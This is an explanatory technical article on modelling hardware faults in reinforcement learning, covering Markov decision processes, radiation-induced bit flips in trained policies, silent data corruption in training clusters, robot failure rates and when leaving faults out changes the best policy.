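# Modelling hardware faults and rare physical disruptions in reinforcement learning environments

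## What does a training environment model contain, and where could a fault enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, controllers for robots and energy systems, and large language models. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, because practice on a real machine is slow and wears the machine out. A simulator can only present the events that its designers wrote into it, and most designers assume that the hardware works, so motors turn on command, sensors measure correctly, and memory returns what the program stored. Real components wear out, come loose and suffer disturbances from outside. Modelling hardware faults means dropping the assumption of working hardware for some components, so that a controller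 can train with a dead motor, for example, before it runs on a machine that has one.

### A robot that collects cans

The standard formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) explains it with a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the robot has two states, a high or a low battery charge. On a high charge, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On a low charge, it can also drive home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone must rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. The transition probabilities are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. In the table, x is the average number of cans from a search and w is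 the smaller number from waiting.

| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | x |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | x |
| high | wait | high | 1 | w |
| low | search | low | β | x |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | w |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A state is Markov if it includes everything about the past that affects the future, so that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

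A policy is the rule that chooses the action. Formally it gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each state s, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The aim is a high return, the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onwards under a given policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

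V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states s′ and rewards r. In words, the value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions. The can robot then has one equation for each charge level:

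V(high) = max { x + γ[αV(high) + (1 − α)V(low)], w + γV(high) }

V(low) = max { βx − 3(1 − β) + γ[(1 − β)V(high) + βV(low)], w + γV(low), γV(high) }

The entries in braces are the values of searching, waiting and, when the charge is low, recharging. The chapter doesn't specify numbers. With illustrative values of α = 0.8, β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, two cans per search and one per wait, the solution is V(high) ≈ 16.95 and V(low) ≈ 15.25. The best policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low.

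Sutton and Barto included one mishap in this table, a flat battery, and gave it a probability and a negative reward. The table does not include a burnt-out arm motor or a stuck charge gauge. It is a nominal model, one in which all the hardware works as designed.

### When the policy cannot see the fault

So far the policy has had direct access to the battery charge, but a real robot relies on a gauge, which may be wrong. Under partial observability, the policy receives an observation o, drawn from a distribution p(o | s), instead of the state s, and it may need to remember earlier observations to act well. Faults often create this situation because few components have a sensor for their own health. Suppose the arm can burn out, but the listed state includes only the battery charge. Three failed searches in a row then make a fourth failure more likely. The listed state does not capture this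 dependence on the past, so the Markov requirement fails.

Observations may contain no trace of the fault. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows which side it is on. Then that probability falls to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera image becomes mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change. The mirroring can be detected only once the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

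### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. If a cosmic ray strikes the can robot's memory and flips a bit, the strike is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. A failure occurs only if the robot then does something wrong, such as driving past its charger. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value before using it or a redundant component masks it. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, such as a cracked gear tooth in an arm that has not lifted anything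 heavy. The paper also counts software bugs, operators' mistakes and sabotage as faults, but hardware modelling needs the physical ones: production defects, wear, and outside disturbances such as radiation.

A permanent fault lasts until the hardware is repaired, though it may cause wrong results only under some operating conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of defective graphics processors (GPUs), traces such faults to manufacturing defects that escape testing, latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear. A transient fault passes without damaging the hardware, but the error it causes can remain. A bit flip in an arithmetic unit spoils one result, while a bit flip in a stored network weight can affect every later decision until the program reloads the weight.

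Faults also differ in whether they give any warning. If a motor controller overheats, sends an alarm and shuts down, the rest of the system can respond. In silent data corruption, the hardware produces a wrong result without an alarm, and the next stage of the computation uses it as valid, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrainSDC*. A modeller can include the alarm in the policy's observation, but the policy can detect silent corruption only through its effects, if at all.

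### Five places where a fault can enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, built by adding "disruptors" to an ordinary MDP. A disruptor is a function that alters one part of the interaction: the state the policy receives, the reward the learner receives, the action that is executed, or the environment's dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues also count the policy's implementation as a component that can change, so the two schemes together give five places where a hardware fault could enter.

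| Place | What changes | Example in the can robot |
|---|---|---|
| Transition to the next state | the probabilities of s′ | A battery cell dies, so that a search drains the charge more often |
| Observation | o, for the same s | The charge gauge sticks at "high" |
| Execution of the chosen action | a becomes another action ã | The motor controller drops the command to go and recharge, and the robot stays put |
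| Reward signal | the observed reward, for the same true reward | A short circuit in the bin's counter registers cans that are not there |
| The policy's own computation | π | A bit flip in a network weight turns "recharge" into "search" |

The first four fit into an environment model. For a transient fault that strikes independently at each step, noise is enough. If the controller drops the recharge command with probability ε, the last row of the robot's transition table splits in two: the charge becomes high with probability 1 − ε and stays low with probability ε. In general, if D(ã | s, a) is the probability that the machine carries out ã when the policy chose a, the new transition probabilities are

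p′(s′ | s, a) = Σ D(ã | s, a) p(s′ | s, ã),

with the sum over all actions ã. A modeller can therefore describe the same dropped command as an action modification or as a change in the transitions, and the robot passes through the same states with the same probabilities either way. Other schemes sort faults differently again. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, assign seven hazards of a warehouse vehicle to the parts of an MDP. Their MDP has no separate observation part, so a noisy sensor has to count as a change in something else.

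A lasting fault has to be recorded in the state, not just added as noise, because only the state carries information from one step to the next in an MDP. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) extends the state with a list of working actuators, the components such as motors that turn commands into motion. Each action has a reliability ρ, the probability that the actuator survives being used. With probability 1 − ρ the actuator fails, the step follows a separate set of malfunction transitions, and every action that needs the actuator becomes permanently unavailable.

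Suppose that only searching can break the can robot's arm, and that the battery drains as usual during the breakdown. The state becomes a pair, charge and arm, and the value of searching on a high charge with a working arm becomes

x + γ{ ρ[αV(high, works) + (1 − α)V(low, works)] + (1 − ρ)[αV(high, broken) + (1 − α)V(low, broken)] }.

With a broken arm, the robot can only wait or recharge. If people then drop cans straight into its bin, one per step, both broken states have a value of 10. At ρ = 0.99, or one breakdown per hundred searches on average, V(high, works) is about 16.48, compared with 16.95 in the nominal model, and the best policy stays the same. Including failure does change the plan in an example from Baldes and colleagues. Their robot has fast wheels and slower, more reliable tracks, and its route crosses a bridge with a minimum speed that only the wheels can reach. A plan made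 without considering failure uses the wheels throughout, but when failure is included, the robot switches to the tracks before the bridge to save the wheels for the crossing.

Including the list of working actuators in the state doubles the number of states for each actuator that can fail, so ten such actuators multiply it by 1,024. Baldes and colleagues also assume that failures are complete, irreparable and detectable. Detectability is the most convenient of these assumptions, because without it the list becomes a hidden part of the state and the problem becomes partially observable. The same happens with a charge gauge that sticks permanently, since the model needs a variable for the gauge's condition that the policy cannot observe.

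A model of reward faults also needs to distinguish the reward the designers want from the reward the learner receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function to the MDP, which maps the true reward in each state to the observed one. In their example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where the function then returns the maximum reward, 1, whatever the true reward is. They prove that if the function can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it forgoes compared with the best policy) is at least half that of the worst policy, which makes learning close to hopeless. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that standard MDPs exclude the problem by assuming secure feedback, and that hardware failures can break this assumption. The problem affects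 only learning. A policy that engineers have frozen and installed no longer uses the reward, so a fault in the can counter spoils only the statistics.

### The policy's own computation

A fault in the computation of the policy is harder to fit into the MDP framework, because the policy belongs to the agent rather than the environment. Sutton and Barto's chapter defines the agent as the learner and decision-maker, and the environment as everything outside it. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors usually count as environment because the agent cannot change them arbitrarily. The chapter also states, "Everything inside the agent is known and controllable." A flipped weight violates this condition. The Bellman equation contains π(a | s) as the intended network defines it, with no term for a processor that computes something else.

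Wibowo and colleagues give the policy two indices, one for its learned parameters and one for its implementation, which covers numerical precision, pruning, and the hardware that executes the network. A change in the implementation can alter the action probabilities while the intended parameters stay the same. They also sort a selection of published robustness studies by the component each one varied. None of those studies tested a change in the policy's implementation or in the observation mechanism.

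The line between agent and environment is still a convention. The chapter allows it to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and by the chapter's rule the processor arguably belongs in the environment, since no policy can rewire its processor at will. One could move the line inwards, treating the network's intended output as the action and the miscomputed output as a modification of that action. This works for a fault that replaces the output with a random action at a fixed rate, but it works badly for a flipped weight. The effect of the flip depends on all the other weights, so the environment would change whenever learning changed the policy, and the transition probabilities of an MDP must not depend on the policy. An agent may also have no way of representing its own hardware.

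### Faults in the computers that run the training

All five examples concern the machine that will use the policy. Training runs on other computers, often thousands of GPUs, which also break. Avižienis and colleagues separate faults that arise during a system's development from those that arise during its use, and they count the developers' tools as part of the development environment, which puts faults in the training computers in the first group. The distinction matters because a fault in the training computers can corrupt a simulator step, which then reaches the learner as an odd transition or a wrong reward, just as a modelled fault would, but corresponds to nothing in the deployed robot.

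*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) describes how this happens in large systems. Many programs called actors run the policy and record the results, while a separate learner updates the policy from those records. A corrupted file contains a sequence of actions that no recent version of the policy would have produced. Osband argues that such surprising failures can dominate an update computed from a limited batch of data, and tests an update rule that gives them less weight. The experiments simulate buggy actors and corrupted rewards in a small task, reversing a string of symbols, not in a full distributed system.

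The closest evidence on silent corruption during training comes from language models. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most disturbances to single computations were small, yet training could still end with different weights. Xia and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training two small models. Errors in the query and key values, which determine how strongly the model relates one word to another, barely changed the training loss when they occurred but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that faded.

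Adding state to the MDP doesn't help against this, because the policy has no action that would repair the cluster. The remedy is to check the computation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that on one recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, interruptions from numerical problems and silent corruption often needed manual investigation. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training several copies of a model in parallel and periodically comparing a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, which should match bit for bit across copies. The report traces extremely large gradients, the quantities that steer each update, during one run to a single machine with silently corrupted arithmetic. After the machine was isolated, training continued through a short period of correction.

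## How often do such faults happen, and what do they do to a trained policy?

Fault rates differ enormously between kinds of hardware. Engineers often express them in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of errors in a billion hours of operation. A chip that computes a robot's movements may have an error from radiation once in several centuries, while the robot as a whole may have some kind of fault after a day or two of running.

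### How a neutron flips a bit

High-energy particles from space strike the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, mainly neutrons. About 13 neutrons per square centimetre reach the ground each hour (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024, *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*). Most pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus in the silicon and releases charged fragments, which leave a trail of loose electric charge. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips. In a logic circuit, the charge causes a brief pulse of current, which matters only if it causes the circuit to store a wrong value.

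These faults are transient, and the probability of a strike does not depend on how long the chip has been running or how many errors it has already had. A constant probability per time step therefore describes them well.

The air absorbs many of the neutrons on their way down, so an aircraft at cruising altitude is exposed to far more of them than a car is. A satellite is above the atmosphere and is hit directly by the original particles. Solar storms increase the exposure of both aircraft and satellites. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar data centre, describes a storm on 11 November 2025 that raised radiation at airliner altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level. Experts estimated that aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. At that rate, a policy with one megabyte of unprotected weights would have a bit flip about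 every 17 hours.

Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that many satellites carry radiation-hardened chips but airliners do not, because these chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair a flipped one. This memory does not protect values inside the processor.

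### Four policies in a neutron beam

Bodmann and colleagues measured what radiation does to trained policies, using publicly available ones for four simulated bodies. Hopper is a single leg with a foot, Walker2D is the lower half of a biped, Half-Cheetah is a flat version of a four-legged animal with one front and one hind leg, and Humanoid has legs, a torso, arms and a head. Each must travel as far forward as it can in a fixed number of steps. The algorithm that trained them, soft actor-critic, maximises the expected value of

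Σ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ],

where the entropy H measures how varied the policy's actions are in state sₜ, and α sets the weight of that variety against the reward r. The policies had therefore practised with randomly varied actions, which many engineers expect to make a controller more robust.

The policies ran on a Coral Edge TPU, a cheap, low-power Google chip for neural networks, whose buffers and main array of multipliers have no error correction. The team placed the chip in the neutron beam at the ChipIR facility in Britain. A Raspberry Pi simulated the body from two metres away, where it received almost no neutrons. At each step it sent the body's state to the chip, received an action and calculated the next state, so a wrong action also changed what the policy observed afterwards. The team compared every step with a fault-free run, and a watchdog detected crashes.

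The beam delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, roughly a billion times the natural flux on the ground. (The paper gives a factor of two billion, which does not match its own flux figures.) In about 62 hours, the chip received as many neutrons as it would in more than five million years of ordinary use. Scaling the results to natural conditions works only if errors in the beam remain isolated, because two strikes in one run would almost never happen in nature. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which used the same facility, therefore kept the rate below one error per 1,000 program executions.

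The highest error rate was 176 FIT, for Half-Cheetah, with 114 from silent corruptions and 62 from crashes. At that rate, a single chip would have an error about every 650 years, but a billion chips would have 176 errors an hour. Bodmann and colleagues compare this with a limit of 10 FIT, which they take from the ISO 26262 standard for safety-critical vehicle systems. Half-Cheetah's rate was 5.26 times Hopper's. More complex bodies generally need more computation, which gives neutrons more opportunities to disturb it. But Humanoid had a lower rate than Half-Cheetah despite needing a more complex policy, and Bodmann and colleagues give no firm explanation for this.

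These rates come from runs on recorded inputs, which waste less beam time because the chip does not have to wait for the simulator. The runs with the simulator had similar rates and also showed what happened to the body. A crash is easier to handle than a silent corruption, because a watchdog can put the robot into a safe position while the computer restarts. The table covers the runs with a silent corruption, which triggers no such response. An error counts as "critical" if the body stopped early or finished with a wrong speed, position or reward after it.

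| Body | Runs that stopped early | Further results |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 82.86% | In 84% of critical cases, it covered at most 70% of the expected distance |
| Walker2D | 81.82% | In 60% of critical cases, it covered at most 60% of the expected distance |
| Hopper | about a third | The other runs split evenly between correct and incorrect finishes, but there were only a few errors in total |
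| Half-Cheetah | none | Most runs finished with a wrong value, though in 80% of critical cases it covered more than 95% of the expected distance |

The paper's conclusion lists Half-Cheetah with Humanoid and Walker2D as bodies that fall in more than 80% of cases, but the results table and the surrounding discussion show Half-Cheetah finishing every run. The distance measurements also support the table. Bodmann and colleagues attribute the difference between Half-Cheetah and the other bodies to Half-Cheetah's stable, four-legged layout. The task's rules may also contribute, because the standard Half-Cheetah task, unlike the other three, does not end a run when the body falls over.

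Humanoid and Walker2D usually fell some time after the first wrong output. In most of these falls, the robot stopped within 0.4 metres of where the fault-free robot would have been at that step, so a small deviation could precede a fall. In 84% of Humanoid's critical cases and 70% of Walker2D's, the first error came in the first half of the run. Neutrons arrive at a steady rate, so a likely reason is that a robot hit near the end has less time left to fall.

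Bodmann and colleagues conclude that controllers trained with soft actor-critic cannot reject disturbances, and they propose hardening policies during training. Their data do not fully support this conclusion. The percentages exclude strikes that had no effect on the chip's output, so they do not give the probability that a neutron makes a robot fall. The paper also doesn't separate strikes that spoiled one calculation from strikes that changed a stored weight, which stays in memory between steps. This distinction matters because recovering from one bad action is much easier than walking with a damaged network.

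### The Airbus A320 grounding

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). A notice from the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers, which move the control surfaces on the tail and wings.

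Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The usual remedy was to return to an earlier version of the software. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) said that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 of them still needed the change. In the US, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft but estimates that only about 550 of them might need work.

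Radiation is a plausible cause, but the official documents do not establish it. SIDC reports that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a bit flip from radiation. The Sun was an unlikely source because no solar proton event was in progress that day, and SIDC considers a cosmic ray from farther away more probable. In its preliminary account, the NTSB mentions only a concern about the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator EASA issued in July, cites a malfunction of the computer and does not mention radiation. The safety engineer Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the cause was still guesswork.

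The computer ran conventional flight-control software, not a learned policy, so the incident provides no evidence about how reinforcement learning responds to bit flips. It better illustrates how much protection a safety-critical controller normally has. Commonly, three channels perform the same calculation and a voter selects the majority result. In the Airbus A380's landing gear software, Daniels and colleagues also kept three copies of each critical value, one with all its bits inverted, and restored a damaged copy from the others. Daniels suspects that the new A320 software contained a function without such cross-checks.

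A faulty sensor unit caused a similar incident in 2008 on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330. The unit sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight computers push the nose down, and more than 100 people were injured, according to SIDC. The computers worked as designed, but their design did not allow for that pattern of false readings.

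### Defective chips in data centres

In data centres, manufacturing defects can cause errors far more often than neutrons do. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) analyses Google's computers and estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that the manufacturer's tests missed, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. Meta found a similar share of affected machines, about one in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which collects published failure figures.

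The defective processors that Google tested produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one about every 51 days. For defective machine learning chips running training jobs, the median was 916,000. If one processor in 1,000 had a rate of 820,000, the average over all of them would be about 820 per billion hours, but almost all of them would have no defect, and the few defective ones would keep giving wrong results until someone removed them. It would therefore be more realistic to decide once per machine whether it has a defect than to give every machine the same small error probability at each step.

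Finding defective machines takes time. On one widely used Google platform, testing before deployment caught only 12% of those the company eventually found.

The errors often differ from a single flipped bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips accounted for less than 40% of the bit-flip events. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", which a simple software check would catch most easily. A simulator that flips one random bit at a time would miss most of these patterns, although neutron strikes may produce a different mix.

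Crashes and other interruptions are even more frequent in large training jobs. When Meta trained the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. The rate per GPU was low, since this works out to about one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours.

### Robots break down much more often

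Robot parts rub, bend and hit the ground, and their faults are often common enough to disrupt ordinary research. The dissertation *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes hardware reliability as a persistent bottleneck, with breakdowns, limited spare parts and long repairs shaping the experiments.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average during a training run with 96 robots, or one per robot every 35 hours. This rate counts hardware and software failures together, so hardware faults alone may be less frequent. The robots lost only 1.3% of their total time to these faults, because the system restarted failed robot programs individually while the other robots continued.

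*System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 of a game-playing robot's 20 recorded failures to hardware problems, such as inconsistent gripping and imprecise movement, and the other nine to perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation. A fault model for this robot would therefore need a failure probability that depends on running time or wear, rather than the constant probability that suits neutron strikes.

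The robot's behaviour can also change the fault rate. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for reinforcement learning research whose early versions had worn feet and gears, cracked shells and a fractured hip cover. One leg broke during an experiment with soft actor-critic. The main causes were ground impacts, loads on the joints and accumulated stress in 3D-printed parts. A policy that moves more gently should therefore break fewer parts, though it has no comparable influence on how many neutrons hit its processor.

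Mature industrial robots are probably much more reliable than these research machines. Their manufacturers claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures (Sickler, 2019, *The fake news about robots and their reliability*), though these are sales figures, not field measurements. The table converts the main rates to common units, but it gives only a sense of scale because the events differ in severity.

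| Machine and event | Hours between events, per machine or chip | Events per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Edge TPU running the Half-Cheetah policy: radiation error | 5.7 million | 176 |
| Industrial robot: failure, by manufacturers' claims | 40,000–100,000 | 10,000–25,000 |
| GPU in the Llama 3 training run: unexpected interruption | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| Google processor with a known defect: wrong output | 1,220 | 820,000 |
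| Robot in the 96-robot fleet: local fault of any kind | 35 | 28 million |

If a simulator reproduced these rates in training episodes that each simulate one hour of operation, a radiation error on the Edge TPU would appear about once in 5.7 million episodes, and many training runs would never include one. A fault like those in the robot fleet would not be rare, appearing about once in 35 episodes, often enough for an agent to encounter it many times through ordinary trial and error.

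## When does leaving a fault out change the best policy?

Leaving a fault out of the model does no harm if the best policy in the nominal model is also the best policy on the real machine. That depends on how often the fault occurs, how much it lowers the return, and whether the policy can do anything about it.

A single decision shows the condition. Suppose the nominal model rates action a above action b by a margin m. On the real machine, a fault follows a with probability ε(a) and then costs L(a), and it follows b with probability ε(b) and then costs L(b). The better choice switches from a to b if

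ε(a)L(a) − ε(b)L(b) > m.

The fault can affect the choice only if the two actions differ in how likely the fault is or how much harm it does. If both are the same, the left side is zero, however severe the fault is.

### Faults that strike whatever the policy does

Suppose that at the end of each step the can robot breaks down for good with probability h, whatever it has just done, and earns nothing afterwards. With r(s, a) for the expected reward of an action, the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

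V(s) = max { r(s, a) + γ[(1 − h) Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + h · 0] },

where the maximum runs over actions and the sum over next states. The last term vanishes, which leaves

V(s) = max { r(s, a) + γ(1 − h) Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) }.

This is the nominal equation with γ(1 − h) in place of γ. If the breakdown also costs a fixed amount C, such as a towing fee, every entry in the braces falls by γhC, so the largest entry stays the largest. The expected towing cost over the robot's life is γhC/(1 − γ(1 − h)) under every policy.

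By the same algebra, discounting can represent the chance that a process stops at random. Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs, quoted by Baldes and colleagues, treats a discounted return as an undiscounted total over a lifetime that is "random and independent of the actions of the decision maker". *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces this observation back to Derman in 1970. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) restate the exact result: if the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Their examples of such stops include a person shutting down a robot and an engine failing because of the weather.

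A nominal model with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to one in which the machine has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Adding a breakdown risk of one in a billion per step lowers the discount factor to 0.98999999901, a change too small to notice.

A larger h could still change the best policy, because a robot with a short life has less reason to invest in its future. But in a finite MDP the best policy changes at only finitely many discount factors, a result that Dewanto and Gallagher credit to Smallwood in 1966. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the can robot has just one such point. On a low charge, recharging beats waiting for cans if

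2γ/(1 + 0.2γ) > 1,

which holds for γ above 5/9, or about 0.556. Starting from γ = 0.9, the breakdown probability would have to exceed 38% per step before the robot should stop recharging and simply wait.

Leaving out a fault matters more for machines with long working lives. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which calls discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime, considers a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. An extra breakdown risk of one in 100,000 per hour would cut the expected life from roughly 490,000 hours to 83,000, which could matter for a decision whose benefits take decades to appear. It is therefore useful to compare h, the breakdown risk per step, with 1 − γ.

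The fixed penalty C can be left out without changing the best policy only if the policy cannot shorten its time at risk. A delivery robot whose task ends at the customer's door is exposed for as long as the trip lasts, so an expected penalty of hC per step gives it a reason to hurry. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, explain that subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy in a task that runs forever, but in a task that ends, a large enough constant makes it best to finish as quickly as possible.

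The argument also needs a known rate. Suppose the rate is constant but nobody knows its value, and describe the uncertainty by a gamma distribution with shape k and rate b. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the probability of surviving to time t as

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)ᵏ,

which falls more slowly than any geometric discount in the long run. The reason is that survival is evidence of a low rate. Something similar happens with the data-centre chips described earlier, a few of which are defective while most are sound: a chip that has worked correctly for a year is less likely to be one of the bad ones. The risk then declines with age, the best policy may depend on age too, and no single value of γ can represent it.

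### Faults the policy can prepare for

Often the policy strongly affects what happens after a fault, even though it has no influence on whether the fault occurs. For example, *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) treats a drone's crash probability as depending mainly on the reliability of its hardware and software. The harm to people on the ground also depends on the size of the impact area, the population density below, and the drone's mass and speed when it lands. The route determines the population density, so two routes with the same crash risk per minute can have very different expected harm.

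Consider a made-up example with a direct route of ten steps over housing and a detour of 14 steps along a river. Each step costs 1. A crash costs 1,000,000 over the housing and 10,000, the price of the drone, over the river. If ε is the crash probability per step, and small, the detour is better when

10ε × 1,000,000 − 14ε × 10,000 > 4,

or when ε exceeds about one in 2.5 million. The detour wins despite giving the drone four more steps in which to crash. A planner with a nominal model would choose the direct route at every value of ε, because in that model drones do not crash.

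Leaving out radiation errors can also change the best policy. A walking robot cannot reduce the number of neutrons that hit its processor, but it could walk with more margin for error, so that one wrong action is less likely to end in a fall. Similarly, the operator of a telecommunications network with failing links can build spare capacity in advance.

A policy can also prepare for a fault by learning what to do after it happens. *PRREACH* (2025) models a drone with a deficient rotor by scaling down the effect of all its control inputs, and combines this with maps of the probability of hitting a person or a building, based on city blocks in Philadelphia. The drone has to use its remaining control to avoid the places where that probability is highest. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint of a robot a health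 value between 0 (nearly disabled) and 1 (fully working). The training program imposes the degradation from outside, and the robot has to infer it from recent movements and adjust its actions.

In such cases the policy's behaviour before the fault might be the same whether or not the model includes the fault. The omission still matters because a nominal model has no states with a weak joint, so the policy is never trained in them. Engineers can sometimes fix this by computing a new policy when the fault occurs, but they have to detect the fault, and the machine has to remain safe while they compute.

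### Faults that use brings on

A policy can also change the probability of the fault. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a map that assigns each cell a probability that an unmanned vehicle will be disabled while passing through it. The lowest probability outside the base is 0.001, so even the safest possible route through 40 cells outside the base has about a 3.9% chance of disabling the vehicle, and a route of the same length through cells with higher probabilities has a greater chance.

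If the fault ends the process, the earlier derivation still works, except that h now depends on the state and action, so the discount factor becomes γ(1 − h(s, a)). Jasso-Fuentes, Menaldi and Prieto-Rumeau (2021) study decision processes with discount factors of this kind, including factors equal to zero or one, and give conditions under which a best policy exists and satisfies a Bellman-type equation. A risky action reduces the weight on all later rewards, so a machine with much reward still to come should avoid risks that would be acceptable near the end of its job.

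Most machines lose one part at a time. Baldes and colleagues model this case with the Fallible Actuator MDP, which includes a list of working actuators. An action u that goes as planned follows the nominal transitions T(s′ | s, u), and one that breaks its actuator follows the malfunction transitions F(s′ | s, u). Separate malfunction transitions are useful because a part can do something unusual as it breaks, such as swinging the robot sideways, before it stops working. The reliability ρ(s, u) depends on the state as well as the action, so the same wheels can be more reliable on a road than on sand.

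Let I be the set of actuators that still work, k the one that action u needs, and R(s, u) the reward. The value of a state is then

V_I(s) = max { R(s, u) + γ Σ [ρ(s, u)T(s′ | s, u)V_I(s′) + (1 − ρ(s, u))F(s′ | s, u)V_{I∖k}(s′)] },

with the maximum over the actions of working actuators and the sum over next states. The first product inside the sum covers an ordinary step. In the second, the robot continues from s′ without actuator k, and V_{I∖k} is the value of doing the best it can with what is left. Shutting down altogether would be the special case in which that value is zero.

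Baldes and colleagues assume that failures are complete, permanent and detectable, and that losing an actuator never improves the robot's prospects. They also treat failures as independent, meaning that a broken actuator does not directly damage another. It can still make the others more likely to fail, because the robot has to use them more.

With m actuators, the model has 2ᵐ times as many states as the nominal one, so a grid of 36 cells has 2,304 states with six actuators and 147,456 with 12. Solving the model as one large MDP became infeasible beyond six actuators in the team's Python program. They reached 12 by splitting it into one problem for each set of working actuators. Because broken actuators stay broken, each problem depends only on itself and on those with one fewer working actuator, so the planner solves the problems with the fewest working actuators first. It also uses the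 values from smaller sets as starting points for larger ones, which is valid because an extra working actuator cannot make the best achievable value worse.
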